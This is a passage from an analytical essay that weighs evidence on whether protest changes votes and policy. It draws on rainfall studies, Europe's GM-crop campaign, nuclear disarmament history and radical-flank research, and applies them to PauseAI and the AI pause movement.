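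Dickens dropped a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests because it failed this kind of test. Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) had tried nine placebo periods, and six gave significant results. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, a month before the protests began, appeared to affect the presidential vote almost as much as rain during them. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggested this was because a wet June often follows a wet spring. Dickens thought this possible but didn't trust the explanation enough to use the study. Social Change Lab had treated the result as causal. On the study's headline figures, including it would have cut Dickens's main measure, the gain in vote share per protester, by about a third, and slightly raised his estimate for vote share overall.

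### What the pooled results show

That left three studies of peaceful protests, covering the Tea Party, Earth Day and the 2017 Women's March, after which women candidates gained votes. Rain had not predicted attendance at the Women's March, so that study used a more complicated mix of weather measures, which Dickens trusted less. Combining the three, he estimated a gain of 1.59 percentage points in vote share, though for Earth Day he used support for environmental spending as a stand-in for votes. The real effect of holding a protest could be larger, because some people march even in the rain, so rainy places had protests too.

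He then tested how unpublished studies that found no effect would change the estimate. For each real study, he added an imaginary one, equally precise, with an effect of zero. The estimate fell to 0.80 points, only just significant at the usual threshold. This method was bound to cut the average by about half, so the drop is little evidence of how many unpublished studies exist. But it shows that a handful would put the result in doubt.

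His estimate for public support was less certain. Support for the protesters' aims rose by 2.68 points, with a standard error of 2.32, so the true effect could easily be zero. When he left the studies on their original scales, the estimate was 5.20 and clearly positive. Because the result depends so much on the choice of scale, campaigners can't use it to predict how many minds a march will change.

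Wasow (2020), also using rainfall, found that violent protests in the 1960s had the opposite effect, lowering Democratic support among white voters by 5.56 points. When Dickens pooled violent and peaceful protests, he could no longer rule out a zero effect. His conclusion therefore depends on separating them, which he defended by arguing that the difference was too large to be chance and also appears in laboratory experiments.

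Dickens ended up 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. He was only about 75% confident in the meta-analysis itself, but weaker evidence raised his overall confidence. He thought Social Change Lab often trusted individual studies too much but got its overall ratings about right, except that "strong" should perhaps be "medium".

He also acknowledged that the protests he analysed were all large, nationwide and American, and that their aims can't have been far outside the Overton window. An AI protest with a few dozen people and an unfamiliar demand differs in nearly all these respects. None of the natural experiments tested whether protest changes policy, so the rating for that question, which matters most to a pause campaign, stayed low.

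Elmore replied that the studies wouldn't have swayed her much if they had found little effect, or a huge one. She admitted that this looked like putting her "vibes" ahead of evidence. She doubted that anyone could control for enough variables with so few historical cases, and compared the question to asking whether persuasive writing works. She valued protests partly for showing commitment and building the movement, which election results don't measure. Her scepticism is reasonable, since the studies describe events very unlike her protests. But it applies equally to the favourable results, so campaigners who share it can't cite Dickens as proof that their own protests work.

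### How Europe stopped genetically modified crops

Votes are only an indirect guide to whether protest can hold back a technology. Grace had listed technologies that people restrained, but had not shown what part protest played. In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, spent 70–80 hours studying one such case, the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. He also surveyed six expert historians.

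Activists had questioned GM crops since the 1980s, but few people had heard of the crops, and Europe had essentially no rules on them until 1990. Opinion shifted after what Harrison calls trigger events. In March 1996 the mad cow disease crisis broke out and the first GM crops arrived, and in February 1997 scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep. Neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with GM food, but newspapers grew more hostile to it and campaigners stepped up their protests. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

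Governments began to act in 1997, when several countries banned GM crops that the EU had approved. Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets with leaflets and media campaigns. Iceland, a British chain, gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major supermarkets followed by the spring of 1999. This showed politicians what shoppers wanted, though Harrison thinks it reinforced a trend that the national bans had started. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, creating a de facto moratorium that lasted until about 2002. By 2018 Europe grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

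Harrison found several reasons for AI protesters to be hopeful. GM crops were profitable, and the companies behind them spent heavily on lobbying but still lost. The public was already uneasy about AI, as it had been about GM food. He found no GM protests in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people, but small stunts got plenty of coverage, such as activists dressed as superheroes taking over Monsanto's headquarters. A protest at Sam Altman's appearance in London in May 2023 also got plenty of coverage.

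Harrison's main reason for pessimism was that AI protesters had no political allies. Green parties sat in several European governments and agreed with the GM protesters, whereas in 2023 Harrison could not find a party in power that wanted to pause AI. He thought this outweighed the reasons for optimism. Judging by the bills before Congress in 2026, AI protesters now seem to have more political support, though none of the bills would impose a general pause.

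The European campaign against GM crops would be hard to repeat with AI for other reasons too. Supermarkets feared losing customers, but AI developers were accepting large losses in pursuit of future gains, so Harrison doubted that a boycott would stop them. A European country could ban a crop on its own territory, while an AI company could leave a strict American state for a lenient one. GM crops also had little military or diplomatic importance, unlike AI.

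A commenter complained that Harrison hadn't mentioned that Europe's restrictions were a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops and that scientists consider them safe. This suggests that a campaign's success may depend little on how good its arguments are, though it doesn't undermine his study, which was about whether protest works. Harrison advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice, with companies as the villains. That may well draw larger crowds, but it would give Miles more reason to worry about what happens to careful reasoning at a protest.

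### How much did protest add?

In a companion post, Harrison looked more briefly at other technologies and guessed how much difference protest had made to each outcome. A range of 5–15% means he guessed that protests raised the probability of the outcome by between 5 and 15 percentage points.

| Outcome | Increase in probability due to protest |
|---|---|
| UK climate policies of 2019 (specific emissions cuts) | 40–70 points |
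| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
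| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison first defined the figure as 100% minus the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway. He corrected the definition after a reader pointed out that it exaggerates the effect, because the outcome may not have been certain even with the protests. The numbers remain guesses, most based on two to five hours of reading per case. He also chose cases in which people had restrained a technology, so the table can't show how often protest fails.

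Even at face value, the table is not very encouraging for a global pause. Harrison gave protest most credit for decisions that a single university or government could make, and much less for international agreements. The campaign against geoengineering tests resembles a pause campaign in one respect, since it stopped the tests before anyone had used the technology on a large scale. But Harrison noted that universities ran those tests, and universities are probably easier to embarrass than companies with billions invested.

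One commenter objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and feared that AI campaigners would draw the wrong lessons. Harrison answered that companies don't necessarily spend as much as they could. He also pointed to Germany, where a 2010 law extending the life of nuclear plants had offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. Merkel's government still reversed course after the Fukushima disaster. This shows that a government can override very large commercial interests, though it took a disaster as well as protesters. AI companies have also grown enormously since Harrison compared them with Monsanto and put OpenAI's value at around $30 billion.

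### The test ban and the Nuclear Freeze

A global pause would need rival powers to agree, so campaigners often cite nuclear disarmament as a precedent. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post calling for a mass movement on AI, Wilson credits public pressure with two treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles.

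Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, supports this reading. *Confronting the Bomb*, a Wilson Center summary of a discussion of his work, reports that he considers public opinion the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons. He found that arms control advanced most when the movement was at its height. Alarm about hydrogen bomb tests fed a wave of activism in the late 1950s, and he credits that activism with the testing moratorium of 1958 and Kennedy's signing of the test ban treaty in 1963.

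Mass protest was one of several outside influences on the test ban. Wittner writes in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* that the Cuban missile crisis gave the negotiations new impetus, and that Cousins, a private citizen, played a critical part in completing them. According to Peace Voice, a peace commentary outlet, Cousins also helped write the Kennedy speech that won over Khrushchev. His role looks more like insider persuasion than public protest. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so the nuclear powers moved their testing underground. With fallout no longer a worry, public pressure for a complete ban declined. A partial limit on AI could weaken a pause campaign in the same way.

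The Nuclear Freeze campaign asked for something closer to a pause. Its founder, Randall Forsberg, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how it won the backing of churches, unions and most of the public, and a place in the Democratic Party's presidential platform. In his view, public opposition to nuclear weapons led Ronald Reagan to drop plans to put the neutron bomb in Europe and to favour the "zero option" of removing all intermediate-range missiles on both sides.

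David Patterson, a historian who used to edit the US government's official record of its foreign policy, agreed at the same discussion that the movement had influence, but called it only one of several important factors and described most leaders as fairly pragmatic about nuclear weapons. Other historians credit the arms build-up instead. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, names John Lewis Gaddis among them, and replies that former Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that American military strength had intimidated them.

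The timing makes it hard to credit the Freeze directly with the INF Treaty. *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, from the disarmament campaign NuclearBan.US, concedes that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, when the movement was most active. The movement nearly disappeared after Reagan's re-election in November 1984, three years before the treaty. NuclearBan.US instead credits boycotts of companies that made nuclear weapons.

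Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, gave an account of the zero option that fits these dates better. He said that he and his colleagues responded to the disarmament movement every day, but were also trying to win over the public themselves. The administration expected Moscow to reject the zero option, and proposed it to gain public support for deploying its own missiles. If Riveles is right, the protests still mattered, because without them Reagan would have had less reason to make the offer. But the protesters couldn't make Moscow accept it, and there was no treaty until a Soviet leader was willing to.

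## Do radical groups help moderate ones, and what has AI protest achieved so far?

A protest group can be unpopular and still help its cause if it makes other campaigners look reasonable. Elmore relied on this idea when she said that radical vegans had made people readier to listen to moderate ones. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones, which can be positive or negative.

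Radical groups can make moderate ones seem milder, as when one group hands out leaflets and another blocks roads. They can also draw attention to a neglected issue, and other groups can then use that attention. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave an example in Transformer's late 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactics, and the group itself said it had not achieved its goals, but insulation became a much more prominent issue and moderate organisations went on to win policy changes. Radicals do harm when the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do. Rogers thought violence was especially likely to have that effect.

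History is a poor guide to which of these effects is stronger. Haines, who coined the term in 1984, found that white donors gave more to moderate American civil rights groups in the 1960s when more radical ones were active. But causation may run the other way, since a group may turn radical in response to a moderate rival's growing support.

### Just Stop Oil on the M25

In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab wanted to know whether this would change people's views of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. It knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 British adults on the Friday before the blockade and 1,415 of the same people in the week after.

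Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, which the lab equated to 1.75 million people. The lab's main evidence was that respondents whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to have warmed most to Friends of the Earth. A link that strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the blockade caused the change. The whole country saw the same news, so the study had no control group of similar people who had lived through the same fortnight without a blockade. COP27, the United Nations climate summit, opened the day before the protests began and ran for almost two weeks. Support for climate policies also rose between the surveys, and the lab thought the summit was largely responsible.

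The lab argued that COP27 couldn't also explain the flank effect, because growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. This weakens the COP27 explanation, but people who followed the news more closely that fortnight could have learned more about both groups. The lab also acknowledged that asking about the two groups one after the other may have sharpened the contrast between them.

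Even if the effect is real, it was probably small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures are in points on the survey's scales, the rise in awareness accounts for about 0.02 points of extra support, a third of the total 0.06-point increase. Most of the 1.75 million would then have started supporting Friends of the Earth for some other reason.

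The lab also saw signs of polarisation. Among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies more, while among everyone else, those who knew more tended to support them less. This pattern was strong in respondents' overall views, but much weaker and not statistically significant in how those views changed over the fortnight, which is the comparison relevant to the protest's effect.

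An earlier study by the lab looked for a backlash and found none. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* describes three surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and near the end of a wave of protests in April 2022, when Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots. 18% of respondents supported the protests and 56% opposed them. Yet average support for the group's goals barely moved, from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error made a substantial fall unlikely. An EA Forum commenter suggested that a few days was too soon for a backlash to show. The lab replied that some backlash would probably have shown at the height of the disruption, but agreed that its surveys would have missed a later change.

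### Radical tactics and radical demands

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with random assignment, which the M25 study lacked. The 2,772 participants first read one of several descriptions of a campaign group, then the same description of a second, moderate group. In the animal rights version, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals, and it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks in blood and entrails.

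When the first group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose slightly in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers differ). In the animal rights experiment, radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group, though people identified with that group a little more. Radical tactics and radical demands both reduced support for the first group itself, and the demands reduced it about twice as much.

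Simpson and colleagues warned that their design may encourage participants to contrast the groups, because participants read about one right after the other. They also noted that in real politics, a movement's opponents may try to associate the moderates with the radicals.

Studies of real news coverage have found more mixed effects. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. In months with more coverage of Last Generation, news articles and comments at left-leaning outlets were more favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future alone would predict.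 Comments at right-leaning outlets were more hostile. The benefit disappeared over longer periods, and among left-leaning commenters it reversed.

Disruptive protest seems to draw attention. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial in which 2,573 people each read a real article about a disruptive British protest. The environment became more salient to them than to 649 people who read nothing. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement.

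This is awkward for PauseAI, which makes a radical demand by moderate means. Transformer notes that PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and PauseAI UK aims for "a more measured tone than a typical advocacy group". If the experiments carry over to AI, PauseAI loses support because of its bold demand and does little to make other groups more popular.

There are two reasons to doubt that these findings carry over neatly to AI protest. First, a pause had majority support in early polls, so the public may not see it as radical in the way that a ban on meat is. Second, Elmore claimed that a bold demand makes licensing look moderate, but Simpson and colleagues measured support for a moderate *group*, so their experiments didn't test that claim.

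The AI protest movement has a more radical flank. In 2025 activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office after deciding that a short PauseAI protest was too easy to ignore. Later that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist, said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. PauseAI could benefit from looking moderate beside such groups, but only if the public can tell them apart. Even an EA Forum reader once blamed PauseAI for a Stop AI press release.

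### Leicht's objection

Social Change Lab thought the positive effect might work best in large movements, where people can easily tell the radical faction from the moderate one. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that people would struggle to make this distinction in AI safety, because few know much about the field and its most visible protesters would shape how everyone else saw it. He thought policy organisations and protest groups would probably also share funders, which would let opponents blame the experts for a protester's mistakes. He pointed to the damage AI safety had already suffered from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had donated to it.

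Leicht also worried that a donor-funded movement could discredit the support AI safety already had. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thought they did so because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. If wealthy donors had spent the previous year building a movement, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed angry calls as manufactured.

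His remaining complaint was that movements can't easily change their demands, while good AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be asking for something unworkable. The problem applies to demands tied to a particular model or amount of computing power. PauseAI UK's proposal partly avoids it by letting an international agency decide when to build more powerful systems, though the agency would still find that decision hard.

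Leicht told a critic that he opposed only strategic efforts to "incubate" a movement, not people who engage with the issue. PauseAI is hard to classify this way because it relies on volunteers but also asks people in AI safety for money. Leicht would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, which paired young people's advocacy with laws against images of child sexual abuse.

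The firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was the kind of event Leicht had feared. By December, Congress was nonetheless considering strict AI bills. Guilt by association evidently did not keep the subject off the agenda, though it may have reduced support for the bills.

### What makes people willing to act?

Leicht predicted that a safety movement would drift towards more popular causes, and research on messages suggests why. In March 2026 Social Change Lab reported a preregistered randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. The lab compared how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest on its index at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14.

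The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the most mobilising harm at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, the 14 means that extinction was a far weaker reason to act than the environment, not that 14% of readers were willing to act. The trial also recorded some actual behaviour, with over a quarter of participants signing a petition for AI regulation.

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a 2025 paper the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, offers three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. The paper recommends talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs. But the lab's middling score for job losses suggests that a harm can worry people without moving them to do much.

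Both pieces of research study messages rather than protests. Survey participants are asked to pay attention to a passage, but people passing a march may notice only the signs or how many people are holding them. In its funding proposal on Manifund, the lab listed the risk that messages that work in an experiment would fail to mobilise people outside it.

People who campaign against AI's present harms have often complained that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Extinction may be a weak recruiting message, but it doesn't seem to reduce concern about other problems.

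### How big are the protests?

Two people attended the first PauseAI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Attendance in London has since grown a great deal, but the counts are rough.

| Date | Protest | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, London | 2 |
| June 2025 | PauseAI at Google DeepMind, London | about 75 |
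| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | about 300 |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable at OpenAI, San Francisco | about two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | "hundreds" to about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | hundreds |

PauseAI UK said in a spring 2026 post that its attendance had doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter objected that half the marchers in February had come with Pull the Plug, which had its own sign-up page. Counting only people who wanted a pause, he put attendance at about 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which doesn't clearly show steady doubling. Miller, PauseAI UK's director, called the points basically valid and said he hadn't meant seven months as a specific number. He thought 150 was a little low for February and noted that Pull the Plug had put the total at 500.

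The November march may have been larger than the trend predicted. Doubling every seven months from 300 people in February would have produced about 700. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, reported about 1,000 people, as did Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

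Events seem to explain the jump better than steady growth does. In September, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller told Foot that growth had been fairly steady until then. The surge is what he had hoped for in 2024, when he argued for having an organisation ready before the public became alarmed. It also complicates the lab's result, because warnings of extinction helped bring these people in. A message that has little effect on most of the public can still draw many people into a movement if it strongly moves a small share of them. But only a small fraction of the new supporters can have marched in November.

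Protests have not grown in the same way in San Francisco, where several of the leading AI companies are based. The October rally there was part of a walkout that Irreplaceable organised across 50 American cities. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and unions had launched the group in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office. They wanted a freeze on AI development, but one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

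### The alliance with campaigners on present harms

PauseAI UK considered the February march a great success in bringing together two camps that had long been at odds. PauseAI UK sees worries about jobs or autonomous weapons as a step towards worrying about extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists different grievances, including misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and the growth of data centres. It calls for regulation and democratic oversight, and doesn't mention a pause.

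By the winter the two groups were marching separately. PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November, and Pull the Plug marched nearly the same route with Extinction Rebellion two weeks later. By the lab's index, the second march had the better message because it raised environmental concerns throughout. But it drew hundreds of people, apparently no more than PauseAI's. One march each is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that the willingness to act people report in a survey predicts attendance.

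Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that broadening its base may be the only way for the movement to get what it wants. Public opposition can stop a data centre, as it did in one small Pennsylvania town after a petition drew over 1,800 signatures. But the signers were protecting their own town, and a local win like this leaves a company free to build elsewhere.

### Has any of this changed policy?

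The clearest results come from lobbying by people who also organise protests. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK points out the timing but offers no evidence that the letter was the reason.

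The group also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which took place in December 2025, and drafted some of the speeches. Miller named three MPs who he believed had used the group's notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the group had proposed to a bill on cyber security. A film screening in Parliament attracted two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and a few staff. The group has gained a respectable amount of access to politicians for the £100,000 or so it spends each year, but Britain had still passed no law specifically on AI by October 2026. No one has shown that the marches helped the group gain that access.

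PauseAI UK expects its larger effects to come later. In one of its two scenarios, protests keep growing until an AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster and forces the prime minister to open talks on a global pause. The same commenter put the chance of this at about 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that the growth trend continues, a 10% chance of a large enough disaster, and a 10% chance that the government responds.

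Miller answered that a disaster would make a government response much more likely, and he put the chance of a disaster at 30%. Changing only that figure raises the estimate to 1.5%. Also assuming a 50% chance that a government would respond raises it to 7.5%. On either man's numbers, the plan depends mainly on a disaster that protesters can't cause and don't want.
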